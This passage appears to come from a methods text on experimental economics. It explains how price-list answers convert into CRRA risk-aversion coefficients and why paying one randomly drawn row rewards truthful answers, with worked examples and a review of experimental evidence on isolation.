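Each row adds €1.25 to the sure amount, but the corresponding ranges of r are unequal. Someone who first accepts €8.75 has an r between 0.93 and 2.00, while someone who switches one row earlier has an r between 2.00 and 3.93, a range almost twice as wide. As r rises, the certainty equivalent approaches €5 but never reaches it, so each further increase in r lowers it by less. Raising r from 0 to 1 lowers the certainty equivalent by €1.34, while raising it from 3 to 4 lowers it by only €0.48.

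The table also applies to lists in other currencies or at other stakes, as long as the payoffs keep the same proportions. *Vaccination for adults and their children* used a lottery paying 9 or 3 yuan and nine sure amounts from 3 to 9 yuan, in steps of 0.75. Each amount is 0.6 times its counterpart in the Innsbruck list. Under CRRA this common factor cancels, so a switch in a given row implies the same range of r on both lists.

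A designer who wants even steps in r can choose the values of r first and then calculate the sure amounts. For the €15 or €5 lottery, steps of 0.5 from r = 0 to r = 2 require sure amounts of €10.00, €9.33, €8.66, €8.04 and €7.50. These amounts are awkward to show participants, which is one reason to prefer round numbers and accept uneven ranges. Csermely and Rabas (2017), in *How to reveal people's preferences*, used this method to make nine price lists comparable. Some lists varied the sure amount, some the probabilities and others one of the prizes. Csermely and Rabas chose the numbers so that, under expected utility and CRRA, a switch in a given row implied the same range of r on every list. A person who fits those assumptions should then switch in the same row each time.

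### Choosing one number

Many statistical analyses need a single coefficient for each person. For someone who switches between €7.50 and €8.75, a researcher can solve the equation at the midpoint, €8.125, which gives an r of about 1.43. The researcher can also solve it at both amounts and average the two values of r, which gives about 1.47. The second figure is higher because r rises faster and faster as the certainty equivalent falls. If the true certainty equivalents of the people in this row are spread evenly between the two amounts, their average r is between 1.43 and 1.47, so both methods give a close estimate.

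The gap widens towards the end of the list. For a person who switches one row before €6.25, the two methods give 2.75 and 2.97. For a person who first accepts €6.25, the money midpoint is €5.625, which gives an r of about 6.87, but the range of r has no upper limit and therefore no midpoint. A common solution is to use the lower limit, 3.93. The same answer can therefore enter the data as 3.9 or 6.9. If one participant in twenty gives this answer, the choice of method changes the group's average r by about 0.15.

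König-Kersting, Lohse and Merkel (2026), in *Attention costs drive differences between active and passive risk-taking*, follow what they describe as the existing literature in assigning each participant the midpoint of their range of r, or the finite limit if the range is open-ended. Their task is similar to a price list. Participants adjust a single even-odds lottery in up to ten steps, which in one version run from a sure €6 to a lottery paying €15 or nothing. The first step away from the sure €6 offers €6.90 or €5.40, and only people with an r above about 3.3 would refuse it, so everyone who keeps the sure €6 receives a coefficient of about 3.3. At the other extreme, people choose the riskiest lottery if their r is below about 0.1. Risk-neutral and risk-seeking participants would therefore both receive 0.1, a slightly risk-averse score. This has little effect on comparisons between groups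 if few people are at the extremes, and the main results also held when König-Kersting and colleagues counted adjustment steps instead.

Huang and Zhu (2026), in *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences*, measured the risk aversion of 468 rural residents in Yunnan, China. Their eleven-row price list keeps the sure amount at 10 yuan and changes the even-odds bet, so the researcher solves the same equation with a fixed c and different prizes. They give each respondent the r at the switching point and assign −0.09 to those who bet in every row. The average r is 0.87, with a standard deviation of 1.37.

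An r of −0.09 is almost risk neutral, but the people who receive it are the most willing to gamble, and some of them may have a much lower r. Coding them this way raises the average. If −0.09 is the lowest score, some respondents must have scored about 2.8 or more to produce a standard deviation of 1.37 around an average of 0.87. Scores this high come from the part of the scale where a small change in the certainty equivalent means a large change in r. The median would be less sensitive to the coding at both ends.

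Reporting the row number avoids the need for a utility function. *Vaccination for adults and their children* measures risk taking by the number of the row where a person switches, and codes never switching as row 10. The row number is enough to rank people, but a statistical model that treats the rows as equal steps makes an assumption about the scale of risk aversion. The code for never switching is harder to defend on this list, because the last row offers a sure 9 yuan, the lottery's best prize. No value of r explains taking the lottery there, but the coding treats that choice as the greatest willingness to take risks.

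Never switching is a sensible answer on a list that stops earlier. On the German list of Dohmen and colleagues, it implies an r below about −0.52.

Holzmeister and Stefan keep the whole range of r and count a person's choices in two tasks as consistent if the two ranges overlap. Suppose someone switches between €7.50 and €8.75 and also makes seven safe choices on the Holt–Laury list, which implies an r between 0.68 and 0.97. The ranges overlap between 0.93 and 0.97, so a person with an r of 0.95 would give exactly these answers, even though the midpoints, 1.47 and about 0.83, suggest two quite different attitudes to risk. Overlap is weak evidence of agreement, as Holzmeister and Stefan acknowledge, since wide ranges overlap easily. Still, comparing ranges prevents a researcher from mistaking the coarseness of a list for a change in someone's preferences. Researchers can also avoid midpoints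 by estimating r statistically from all the choices.

### Lotteries that can pay nothing

When the worse prize is zero and r is below 1, the last term of the indifference equation disappears, and r has an exact formula. The equation becomes c^(1−r) = p·x^(1−r). Dividing by x^(1−r) and taking logarithms gives

r = 1 − ln p / ln(c/x).

Both p and c/x are between 0 and 1, so both logarithms are negative and their ratio is positive. The formula subtracts this ratio from 1, so r is below 1 for any positive certainty equivalent, however small. The table shows this for a lottery that pays €10 or nothing at even odds.

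| Certainty equivalent | r |
|---|---|
| €5.00 | 0 |
| €4.00 | 0.24 |
| €3.00 | 0.42 |
| €1.00 | 0.70 |
| €0.10 | 0.85 |
| €0.01 | 0.90 |

A person who would swap an even chance of €10 for one cent is extraordinarily cautious, but has an r of only 0.90. On the Innsbruck list, the same coefficient indicates ordinary caution. A participant in Innsbruck can show an r of 2 by valuing the €15 or €5 lottery at €7.50, but no answer on the list with the €10 lottery can produce an r that high.

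The limit arises because CRRA assigns a utility of minus infinity to a payoff of zero when r is 1 or more. Small positive payoffs can also have extreme effects. In Wakker's example, a person with a coefficient of 2 prefers two cents for certain to an even chance of one cent or a million dollars. With this coefficient, an even-odds lottery is always worth less than twice its worse prize, however large the better prize is.

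For this reason, *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026), a theoretical paper on choice with random errors, uses CRRA only for payoffs bounded away from zero. Wakker suggests as a rule of thumb that the lowest payoff be at least about a tenth of the highest. The Innsbruck lottery easily meets this condition, since its worse prize is a third of the better one.

Lists with a zero prize remain common. *Beyond attention*, an experiment on methylphenidate and honesty, offered an even chance of 200 tokens (£20) or nothing against sure amounts that fell from 200 tokens to 0 in steps of 10. Anyone with an r above about 0.77 would take even 10 tokens instead of the gamble. Participants also completed a second table, in which the researchers moved each sure amount up or down by at most 3 tokens. This can narrow the range for the certainty equivalent, but it cannot remove the limit on r.

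The zero prize also affects who never switches. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a list with an even chance of $6 or nothing. The sure amounts run from $0.50 to $5.00, mostly in 25-cent steps. The dataset records "not available" for anyone who never switches. Under CRRA, everyone with an r above about 0.72 would take every sure amount, even the $0.50, and so never switch. A person with logarithmic utility has an r of 1, which is unremarkable on other lists, but would have no score on this one. If there are many such people, the average for the remaining respondents understates the whole group's risk aversion.

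Wakker discusses adding a small amount to every payoff before applying the formula, so that no payoff is zero. The result depends heavily on the amount. For a person who values the €10 or nothing lottery at €1, adding one cent to all three payoffs raises r from 0.70 to 0.79, and adding €1 raises it to 1.80. Nothing the person did supports either addition, so justifying one requires arguing that the person thought of the payoffs as coming on top of that sum. It is better to choose a lottery with a worse prize well above zero before running the experiment.

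### Counting other money as part of the payoff

Adding money to the payoffs has a similar effect when the lowest prize is already positive. Take the person who is indifferent between €7.50 and the €15 or €5 lottery, and whose r is 2 if only the experiment's prizes count. Suppose the researcher assumes instead that this person also counts €100 they already have. The choice is then between €107.50 and an even chance of €115 or €105, and the same indifference gives an r of about 26.

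| Money added to every payoff | Choice in the equation | r |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | €7.50 or a toss for €15 or €5 | 2 |
| €4 | €11.50 or a toss for €19 or €9 | 3 |
| €100 | €107.50 or a toss for €115 or €105 | 26 |
| €1,000 | €1,007.50 or a toss for €1,015 or €1,005 | 246 |

The second row uses the €4 that Holzmeister and Stefan paid each student for showing up. Counting this fee as part of the payoff raises r from 2 to 3.

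The coefficient rises because it measures aversion to proportional risks. A difference of €10 between the prizes is large beside €5 and trivial beside €1,005. Someone who gives up €2.50 of expected value to avoid a risk of less than one percent of their money must dislike proportional risks intensely. For gambles that are small relative to total money, the premium depends mainly on r/x, the absolute risk aversion, so r has to grow roughly in line with x to explain the same choice. Wakker gives an example with larger sums. A person who values an even chance of $400 or $200 at $299 has an r of 0.06. If the researcher adds $100,000 to each payoff, the same premium of $1 implies an r of 20. (Wakker writes r for the exponent, so these coefficients appear there as 0.94 and −19.)

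Adding wealth also makes the list less precise. Without wealth, a switch between €8.75 and €10 implies that r is between 0 and 0.93. With €100 of wealth, the same switch implies that r is between 0 and about 11.4, a range that includes almost every value economists consider plausible.

Most experimenters leave wealth out and set x = 0 at the participant's situation before the experiment. Wakker thinks participants see the prizes in much the same way, as gains on top of what they have. Csermely and Rabas told participants about the €3 show-up fee only after they had made all their choices, so nobody could have added it to the prizes while deciding.

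Wakker cites a study by Cohen and Einav that used annual income as a stand-in for wealth. The median coefficient was between 0 and 1, but the mean was well above 46. In macroeconomics and finance, where payoffs are large sums such as total consumption, a coefficient of about 2 is common. Experiments with payoffs of up to about $200 usually give values between 0 and 1. Wakker argues that these figures are compatible because they describe different ranges of x. He therefore advises researchers who publish an r to report where they set x = 0 and how large the payoffs were.

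### A switch between two lotteries

On the Holt–Laury list, both options are lotteries ($2.00 or $1.60 against $3.85 or $0.10), so the researcher sets their expected utilities equal. With p as the probability of the higher prize, a person is indifferent when the possible gain from choosing the riskier lottery balances the possible loss:

p·[u(3.85) − u(2.00)] = (1−p)·[u(1.60) − u(0.10)].

Putting in the CRRA formula and rearranging gives the odds of the higher prize at which the person is indifferent:

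p/(1−p) = [1.60^(1−r) − 0.10^(1−r)] / [3.85^(1−r) − 2.00^(1−r)].

For r = 0.5 the powers are square roots. The top of the fraction is 1.265 − 0.316 = 0.949 and the bottom is 1.962 − 1.414 = 0.548, so the odds are about 1.73 and p is about 0.63. This person makes six safe choices, taking the safer lottery through row 6, where the probability is 0.6, and the riskier one from row 7 on, where it is 0.7 or higher.

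The researcher finds the range of r that produces six safe choices by solving the equation at both probabilities. At p = 0.6 the odds are 1.5 and bisection gives an r of 0.41. At p = 0.7 the odds are 2.33 and r is 0.68. These are the limits that Holt and Laury report for six safe choices.

The estimated range of r can be used to predict a certainty equivalent, which the Holt–Laury list does not measure. A person with an r between 0.41 and 0.68 should value the €15 or €5 lottery between €9.09 and €9.45. On the Innsbruck list, this person switches between €8.75 and €10, as does everyone who makes five safe choices on the Holt–Laury list and most people who make seven. The Holt–Laury list therefore separates these people more finely, if the CRRA formula is correct for both lotteries.

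Its outer ranges are open too. r is only known to be below −0.95 for people who make at most one safe choice, and above 1.37 for those who make nine or ten. When Holt and Laury multiplied the prizes by 90, 6 of the 18 participants chose the safer lottery until the last row, where the higher prize was certain. The average r of the 18 would depend heavily on the value assigned to those six. Holt and Laury instead compared the average number of safe choices, which was 7.2 at these stakes and 5.3 when the same participants first chose between the small prizes.

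## Why is one row drawn at random for payment, and when does that reward truthful answers?

Converting a switching point into r assumes that people choose in each row what they would choose if it were the only row. Experimenters try to give them a reason to do so by paying for one row drawn at random. After Ruth has answered all five rows of her list, the experimenter draws one, for example by rolling a die, and gives her the option she chose there. If she chose the coin toss, the experimenter tosses a coin and pays her $40 or $10. Her other four answers earn her nothing. On a Holt–Laury list, the experimenter can roll a ten-sided die once to pick the row and again to play out the lottery the participant chose.

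The draw comes after Ruth has made all her choices because, if she knew in advance that only row 4 would count, she would have no reason to think about the others.

### What goes wrong when every row counts

Paying for every row would be expensive and would also change participants' answers. On the German list of Dohmen and colleagues, a risk-neutral participant would earn about €3,100 on average if all twenty rows were paid.

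Suppose Ruth has r = 1, so a single toss is worth $20 to her. The experimenter now pays for all five rows, with a separate toss for each row in which she chose one, and Ruth cares about her total earnings. She takes the toss in rows 1 and 2 and the sure $26 and $30 in rows 4 and 5, which together bring her $76, $106 or $136. A further toss in row 3 is then worth about $24.09 to her, so she prefers it to the sure $22. It is worth more than a single toss because its risk is small beside earnings of around $100, and a loss in one row may coincide with a win in another. A researcher who saw her switch between $22 and $26 would conclude that her r was between about −0.21 and 0.60.

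If the experimenter also plays out each row before asking about the next, Ruth's luck affects her answers. Suppose she has just won $40 when she reaches the choice between the toss and $22. Counting that $40, she values the toss at $23.25 and takes it. If she has won only $10, she values the toss at $21.62 and takes the $22. With random-row payment, Ruth receives only the option she chose in the drawn row, so she has no other winnings to count.

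### The argument for truthful answers

Suppose Ruth prefers the $22 in row 3 but considers choosing the toss. The table shows what she would receive for each result of the draw.

| Row drawn | Truthful answers | False answer in row 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coin toss | Coin toss |
| 2 | Coin toss | Coin toss |
| 3 | $22 | Coin toss |
| 4 | $26 | $26 |
| 5 | $30 | $30 |

The false answer matters only if the experimenter draws row 3, and then Ruth gets something she likes less. More false answers don't help, since each affects only its own row. Economists say the truthful answers dominate the false ones.

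The argument needs only one assumption about Ruth, statewise monotonicity, which means that she prefers one gamble to another if it gives her a better result for some outcome of the draw and a worse result for none. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018) prove in *Incentives in Experiments* that random-row payment is incentive compatible for anyone who satisfies this assumption. Ruth's best answer in each row is therefore the option she would choose if that row were the only one, whatever her reason for valuing the toss as she does. For example, her utility curve may bend, or she may feel that tails is more likely than heads.

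They also prove that if researchers assume nothing beyond statewise monotonicity, paying for one randomly chosen problem is "essentially the only" incentive-compatible rule. A rule that always paid row 3 would give Ruth no reason to answer the other rows truthfully. A rule that paid two rows together would give her a bundle, and statewise monotonicity does not restrict how she values bundles. She might prefer two tosses together to two sure amounts, even if she prefers each sure amount to a single toss.

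The word "essentially" allows for some variations. The rows need not be equally likely to be drawn, as long as each has some chance. The experimenter can also include in the draw a choice that the participant never made directly, if their other answers always determine it. For example, someone who has chosen between every pair of three options has revealed which of the three they like best.

Azrieli, Chambers and Healy show that paying for every row can also be justified, but under a different assumption, that a person's favourite options in the separate rows together make up their favourite bundle. Ruth violated this assumption when her earnings from the other rows led her to take the toss in row 3.

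### Stating a price instead of filling in a list

The same reasoning underlies the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) pricing procedure. A person states the lowest sure amount they would take instead of a lottery, and the experimenter draws an amount at random. If the drawn amount is at least as high as the stated one, the person receives it. Otherwise they play the lottery. Suppose Ruth values the toss at $20 but states $24. If the experimenter draws $22, she gets the toss when she would prefer the money. If she states $16 and the experimenter draws $18, she gets the money when she would prefer the toss. She avoids both mistakes by stating $20.

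A price list is a discrete version of this procedure. Each amount the experimenter might draw is a row, and the stated price is the switching point. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, uses this equivalence to explain the procedure more simply. Participants see a list of 2,000 rows, each offering a choice between a cheeseburger and an amount of money, from one cent to $20 in one-cent steps. They name the amount at which they would switch, and the experimenter fills in the rows and draws one. Healy thinks experimenters find the procedure confusing to explain because they usually present it as a kind of auction. He cites an experiment by Holt and Smith on judging probabilities, in which participants answered more accurately when they saw a list than when the experimenters described the same payment rule in terms of a randomly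 drawn number.

A list may be clearer than the pricing procedure, but it gives participants the same incentives. Some economists have argued that lists avoid the procedure's problems because participants choose between two options instead of stating a number. Freeman and colleagues object that the theoretical criticism of the procedure is about its payment rule, which lists also use.

### The compound-lottery objection

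This criticism came out of research on preference reversals, which are apparent contradictions between people's stated valuations and their choices. Holt (1986), in *Preference Reversals and the Independence Axiom*, and Karni and Safra (1987), in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, suggested that the payment rule might cause the reversals. Karni and Safra showed that people with a consistent ranking of lotteries can produce reversals if they violate the independence axiom, the condition that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. They also proved that the design of many of these experiments measures true certainty equivalents if and only if people's preferences fit expected utility.

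Freeman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a person we can call Omar. He prefers $3 for sure to an 80 percent chance of $4, a 90 percent chance of $4 to the sure $3, and a 40 percent chance of $4 to a 50 percent chance of $3. His first and third preferences together violate the independence axiom. Under this axiom, halving the chance of winning in both options should not change which one he prefers. Halving turns the sure $3 into a 50 percent chance of $3 and the 80 percent chance of $4 into a 40 percent chance of $4, so Omar should prefer the 50 percent chance of $3. Many people show this pattern, called the certainty effect, because they are especially averse to risk when one option is certain.

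One simple rule that produces Omar's preferences is to value every gamble at

0.9 × average payoff + 0.1 × worst possible payoff.

This is a special case of a model that Freeman and colleagues use. In it, a sure amount is worth its full value, and a gamble that might pay nothing is worth a tenth less than its average payout.

| Option | Average payoff | Worst payoff | Value to Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
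| $3 for sure | $3.00 | $3 | $3.00 |
| $4 with a 90% chance | $3.60 | $0 | $3.24 |
| $4 with an 80% chance | $3.20 | $0 | $2.88 |
| $3 with a 50% chance | $1.50 | $0 | $1.35 |
| $4 with a 40% chance | $1.60 | $0 | $1.44 |

Omar now gets a list with two rows. Row 1 offers $3 or a 90 percent chance of $4, and row 2 offers $3 or an 80 percent chance of $4. The experimenter will draw one row, each with probability one half. Suppose Omar merges the draw and the lotteries into a single lottery over final payoffs. He can answer the list in four ways.

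| Choice in row 1 | Choice in row 2 | Chance of $4 | Chance of $3 | Chance of $0 | Value to Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 at 90% | $3 (truthful) | 45% | 50% | 5% | $2.97 |
| $4 at 90% | $4 at 80% | 85% | 0% | 15% | $3.06 |
| $3 | $3 | 0% | 100% | 0% | $3.00 |
| $3 | $4 at 80% | 40% | 50% | 10% | $2.79 |

Omar does best by taking the gamble in both rows, although he would take the $3 if row 2 were his only choice. Once he has chosen the gamble in row 1, he might leave with nothing no matter what he chooses in row 2, so the $3 no longer offers the certainty that made it attractive. The researcher would see him choose an 80 percent chance of $4 over $3 and would underestimate his risk aversion.

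Merging the rows does not affect someone who follows expected utility. For that person the combined lottery is worth

½ × (expected utility of the choice in row 1) + ½ × (expected utility of the choice in row 2),

so the best choice in row 2 is the same whatever they chose in row 1.

A sure-payoff list is especially vulnerable to merging because every row has a certain option. Under Omar's rule, Ruth's coin toss is worth 0.9 × $25 + 0.1 × $10 = $23.50, a risk premium of $1.50. Suppose he fills in a list of sure amounts from $11 to $39 in steps of $1 and merges the rows. He prefers the toss to the lowest amounts, and once he has chosen it in one row, his worst possible payoff is $10 whatever he chooses in the others. Those other choices then matter only through his average payoff, so he keeps choosing the toss until the sure amount reaches $25, which makes him look risk neutral. Where both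 options in every row are risky, Freeman and colleagues see no strong reason to expect a bias in one direction. The Holt–Laury list is close to this case, since only row 10 has certain payoffs.

### Which assumptions are in dispute

Omar's case seems to contradict the argument for truthful answers. If the experimenter draws row 2, his false answer gives him an 80 percent chance of $4, which he likes less than $3. If the experimenter draws row 1, the false answer makes no difference. Omar therefore violates statewise monotonicity by preferring the false answer, even though the truthful one dominates it. He isn't being foolish about money, since the false answer raises his average payoff from $3.30 to $3.40 in return for more risk.

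The disagreement is about how people evaluate a compound lottery, one whose prizes are themselves lotteries. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy assume that replacing one of those prizes with something a person likes better always makes the compound lottery better for that person. For a price list, this is what statewise monotonicity means, and Freeman and colleagues call it compound independence. Karni and Safra instead model people who multiply the probabilities of the two stages and care only about the final probability of each payoff, which economists call reduction.

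Segal proved in 1990 that anyone who satisfies both conditions also satisfies the independence axiom. A person like Omar, who violates the axiom, must therefore violate at least one of the conditions, and the payment rule works for him only if he violates reduction.

| Ranking of simple lotteries | Treatment of the random draw | Best answers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies independence | Multiplies the probabilities | Truthful |
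| Violates independence | Treats each row as the only choice | Truthful |
| Violates independence | Multiplies the probabilities | Possibly false |

Both theorems are correct, and Healy accepts that researchers who doubt expected utility but believe in reduction should not trust random-row payment. Whether people reduce compound lotteries by multiplying the probabilities is an empirical question.

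Most experiments find that people do not reduce compound lotteries as expected utility requires, according to *Pay Every Subject or Pay Only Some?* (Anderson, Freeborn and McAlvanah, 2019). The paper cites an example from Kahneman and Tversky, who asked people to imagine a game with a 75 percent chance of ending at once with nothing. Those who got through would receive their choice of a sure 3,000 or an 80 percent chance of 4,000, and 78 percent preferred the sure amount. When Kahneman and Tversky instead described the final chances directly, as a 25 percent chance of 3,000 or a 20 percent chance of 4,000, only 35 percent preferred the 3,000. People seemed to ignore the first stage of the game, as isolation requires.

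Anderson and colleagues also compared two lists with the same final chances. In one, 96 students knew that only one participant in eight would be paid. In the other, everyone would be paid according to their choices, but each prize had an eighth of its former probability. A student who multiplied the probabilities would have answered both lists the same way, but the students were significantly more cautious on the list with the small probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky had found the opposite, with more caution when the payment was decided in two stages. In neither study did people fully merge the stages into a single probability.

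This evidence favours the payment rule but is not conclusive. Freeman and colleagues think a table makes the draw and the other choices unusually conspicuous. They also show that their argument does not require full reduction, since a person who gives the final probabilities even some weight may answer falsely. To learn how often this happens, researchers have to compare answers in a list with answers to the same choices presented one at a time.

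Researchers who use random-row payment to estimate models without the independence axiom may need that axiom to trust their data. Harrison and Swarthout found that their estimates of one such model changed significantly when they used a payment procedure that requires the axiom.

### When later rows depend on earlier answers

In finer lists like those in the Danish experiment, the rows depend on earlier answers, unlike the rows so far, which were fixed in advance. If Ruth switches between $18 and $22, for instance, the experimenter gives her a second list with $19, $20 and $21.

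Ruth can exploit this. Suppose she has r = 1 and knows that the experimenter will draw one of the eight rows from the two lists. If she answers truthfully, the experiment is worth about $22.14 to her. If she pretends to switch between $26 and $30, she has to take the toss in the rows that offered $22 and $26, but her second list then offers $27, $28 and $29. She accepts all three, and the experiment is worth about $23.87 to her. The dominance argument fails because a false answer changes what other rows offer.

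The experimenter could keep the second list secret until Ruth has finished the first. But Echenique and Prasad point out that experimental economists are expected to tell participants as much as possible about the design.

Echenique and Prasad analyse a list that stops early to ask fewer questions. The experimenter raises the sure amount until the person accepts it, then draws one of the questions asked so far for payment. On Ruth's list, she can accept the $22 or reject it and wait for a higher amount.

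| Amount accepted | Chance of receiving it | Otherwise | Worth to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22 (truthful) | 1/3 | Coin toss | $20.65 |
| $26 | 1/4 | Coin toss | $21.36 |
| $30 | 1/5 | Coin toss | $21.69 |

Ruth holds out for $30. A risk-neutral person would accept $26 if they were truthful, but they also do best by holding out for $30, so the experimenter can't tell the two apart.

Echenique and Prasad do not make this list truthful. They find conditions under which people exaggerate by a predictable amount, which the experimenter can then subtract. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the chances of receiving the accepted amount when the list stops after one question, two questions and so on. Their proof requires

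pₜ₊₁ < (Kℓ/2M) × pₜ,

where ℓ is the step between sure amounts, K is the least that an extra dollar adds to utility, and M is the largest difference in utility between the lottery's two prizes. A person whose certainty equivalent is exactly one of the listed amounts then does best by stopping one step late. With further assumptions about how utility functions differ between people, the experimenter can place anyone's certainty equivalent within an interval two steps wide.

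The usual equal draw fails this condition because the chances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on never fall by more than half from one question to the next. If the list has n steps, utility rises by at least Kℓ at each step, so M is at least nKℓ and each chance must be less than 1/(2n) of the one before. With ten steps, someone who accepted the third amount would have less than a 1 in 400 chance of receiving it. Participants may not bother to calculate their best answer when so little depends on it, and if they answer truthfully instead, subtracting a step introduces an error.

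Experimenters can ask even fewer questions with a binary search, which starts in the middle and halves the range each time. Searching 1,000 amounts this way takes about ten questions. Suppose the possible amounts run from $16 to $28 in steps of $2 and Ruth's certainty equivalent is $20. If she is truthful, she accepts $22, turns down $18 and accepts $20. But if she turns down $22, the next offers are $26 and $24, and she can accept both. Drawing one of the three questions at random for payment therefore rewards her for lying on the first. Echenique and Prasad propose a payment that depends only on where the search ends, using the same steeply falling chances and the same correction.

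A simpler solution follows from Healy's cheeseburger list. The experimenter fixes a complete list in advance, uses the adaptive questions only to fill it in, and draws one row for payment from the whole list, including rows the participant never saw. Ruth then cannot get better offers by turning down $22, because the chance of drawing each offer is already fixed. Statewise monotonicity is again enough to make truthful answers best.

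Freeman and colleagues used a related design in which some participants first answered unpaid questions that narrowed down their switching point, then received a complete list with those answers filled in. They could change any row before the draw. Among participants who switched only once, 29 percent of those with one list and 43 percent of those with two lists changed at least one answer. Paying according to the preliminary answers would have ignored these changes.

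### How much does one answer matter?

Truthful answers can earn participants too little extra money for them to notice. Suppose a participant on the German list values the lottery at €85 but turns down a sure €90 and switches only at €100. The mistake costs €5 if the €90 row is paid. With twenty rows and one participant in seven paid, the chance of that is 1 in 140, so the expected cost is less than four cents. Healy mentions making rows near the likely switching points more likely to be drawn, but equal chances are easier to explain.

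People might also treat each payoff as smaller because its row is unlikely to count. Laury (2006), in *Pay One or Pay All*, tested this with ten choices. The study paid some participants for one randomly drawn choice, some for all ten at the same stakes, and some for one choice at ten times the stakes. Raising the stakes changed the choices significantly, but they did not differ significantly between paying for one choice and paying for all ten. Laury takes this as support for random payment.

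However, two effects could have cancelled out in this comparison. People who are paid for all ten choices can let their risks average out, which makes them less cautious. People who mentally shrink the payoffs should also be less cautious, since Holt and Laury found less risk aversion at lower stakes.

Paying only some of the participants adds another random draw. In theory this is harmless, because a false answer still matters only when both the row and the participant are drawn. But Anderson and colleagues found that it changed the answers in an experiment where 192 students completed versions of the Holt–Laury list under three payment schemes.

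| Prizes | Who received payment | Average number of safe choices | Typical r |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 or $25.60 against $61.60 or $1.60 | Everyone | 6.31 | 0.53 |
| The same | One in eight | 6.01 | 0.47 |
| One-eighth of these amounts | Everyone | 5.75 | 0.42 |

All the differences were statistically significant. Students who treated each row as their only choice would have answered the first two versions the same way, so isolation was incomplete. The effect of paying one student in eight was small, about a fifth of the standard deviation between people, but Anderson and colleagues note that it is larger than the average difference in risk taking between men and women in a review of 150 studies. Two earlier studies had found no significant effect, but they had smaller samples and compared different people under each scheme.

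Paying one student in eight costs the same on average as paying every student an eighth as much, but it gave results closer to those from paying every student in full. It is therefore the better choice on a limited budget.

Researchers who only want to rank people by risk aversion could ignore a bias that was the same for everyone. Anderson and colleagues report rank correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.75 between the schemes and conclude that the payment scheme also affects the ranking. But no student completed the same scheme twice, so some of the changes in rank may reflect inconsistency in the students' answers.

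## Do people answer a row in a list as they would answer it alone?

Random-row payment works as intended if people treat each row as their only choice. To test this, economists compare a choice that one group makes alone with the same choice inside a longer task. For example, they might randomly assign people to two groups. They offer the first group only row 3 of Ruth's list, the coin toss or $22, and pay everyone for that answer. The second group fills in all five rows under random-row payment. If people treat each row as their only choice, about the same share of each group should take the $22.

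Most of these experiments use different people in the two groups, because people like to stick to an answer they have just given. In 1989 Camerer told 80 participants which of their thirteen choices would count and let them revise it, but only two did. Calford and Chakraborty (2025), in *Validated RIS*, contrast this with a question repeated during the experiment, which people answered the same way only 68.4 percent of the time.

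Using different people makes a difference harder to detect, because each person in the first group gives only one answer. With 40 people per group and answers split roughly evenly, an experimenter has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 30 percentage points or more. Groups of about that size were common, so many findings of no significant difference are weak evidence that people treat each row in isolation.

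### Early tests

Starmer and Sugden ran an early test in 1991. Participants answered 22 questions about pairs of lotteries, the first twenty of them hypothetical. Some knew which of the last two questions would count, while others knew only that a random draw would pick one. In 1998 Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden reported an experiment with 202 people, who each made twenty choices. One group was paid for the first choice, another for the second, and the rest for a choice drawn at random.

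Neither the 1991 team nor the 1998 team could reject isolation statistically, but the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests. In *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy (2026) calculates p-values of 0.356 and 0.043 for two comparisons in the 1991 data, which had 40 people per treatment, and 0.685 and 0.120 for the corresponding comparisons in the 1998 data.

None of the early tests contained a list, as Freeman and colleagues point out. But some experimenters took the test results as support for price lists too, since a list is a series of choices between two options.

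Later experiments were less favourable to isolation. Harrison and Swarthout (2014) found that people who made one choice chose differently from people who made many, even though the second group saw each choice on a separate screen and did not know what was coming. Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt also reported failures of isolation in 2014 and 2015.

It is hard to know what caused these failures. Healy gives the example of a choice between $4 and an even chance of $10. Suppose one group makes only this choice, while another also chooses between $3 and an even chance of $12. If the second group answers the first question differently, the reason may be random payment or the comparison with the other pair of options. To separate the two, the experimenter has to show everyone both questions and tell one group that only the first affects their payment.

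Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt included a group like this in 2015, at a referee's request. Its members made all five choices in the experiment, knowing which one would count, and they took more risks than people who saw a single choice. So the other questions changed people's answers even though those questions could not affect payment. In a pooled analysis, this group also differed from participants paid for one choice picked at random, but Healy analyzed the data pair by pair and found no significant differences.

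### A choice inside a price list

Freeman and colleagues made the comparison with a price list and 571 online workers. Each row of their list offers a choice between a sure $3 and a lottery that pays $4 or nothing. The chance of winning the $4 falls from 100 percent in row 1 to 50 percent in row 26. Row 11 offers $3 or an 80 percent chance of $4, and other participants made only this choice. A second list halved all the probabilities, so that neither option was certain. The table shows how many people took the riskier option.

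| Choice | Alone | In a list |
|---|---|---|
| $3 for sure, or an 80% chance of $4 | 23% | 45% |
| A 50% chance of $3, or a 40% chance of $4 | 30% | 38% |

The first difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the second is not (p = 0.17). Under CRRA, anyone who prefers the sure $3 has an r above about 0.22. An estimated 77 percent of people are at least that risk averse when the choice is presented alone, but only 55 percent are when it is a row in the list.

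Freeman and colleagues attribute the gap to the payment rule. If people merge the rows as Omar does, the $3 in the first list is no longer certain, whereas the second list had no certain payment to begin with.

Some of their other results fit this explanation less well. People who made two separate choices, knowing that a random draw would decide which one counted, took the gamble over the sure $3 about as often as people who made only one choice (24 and 23 percent). Random payment had no visible effect on this choice, though each group had only about 40 people. The explanation also depends on the certainty effect, but the difference between 23 and 30 percent among people who made only one choice could easily be chance.

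People's tendency to switch near the middle of a list may account for part of the gap. The middle of the first list is below row 11, so anyone who switches there takes the gamble in row 11. When Freeman and colleagues left out the 32 people who switched exactly in the middle, 39 percent of the rest still took the gamble. The gap therefore does not depend on those 32 people, though others may have been drawn towards the middle less strongly.

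The researchers had hoped that the unpaid preliminary questions, shown on separate screens, would close the gap. The questions made answers more orderly, raising the share of people who switched at most once from 85 to 96 percent. But people were still much more willing to gamble in row 11 than when they saw that choice alone.

### Is it the payment or the presentation?

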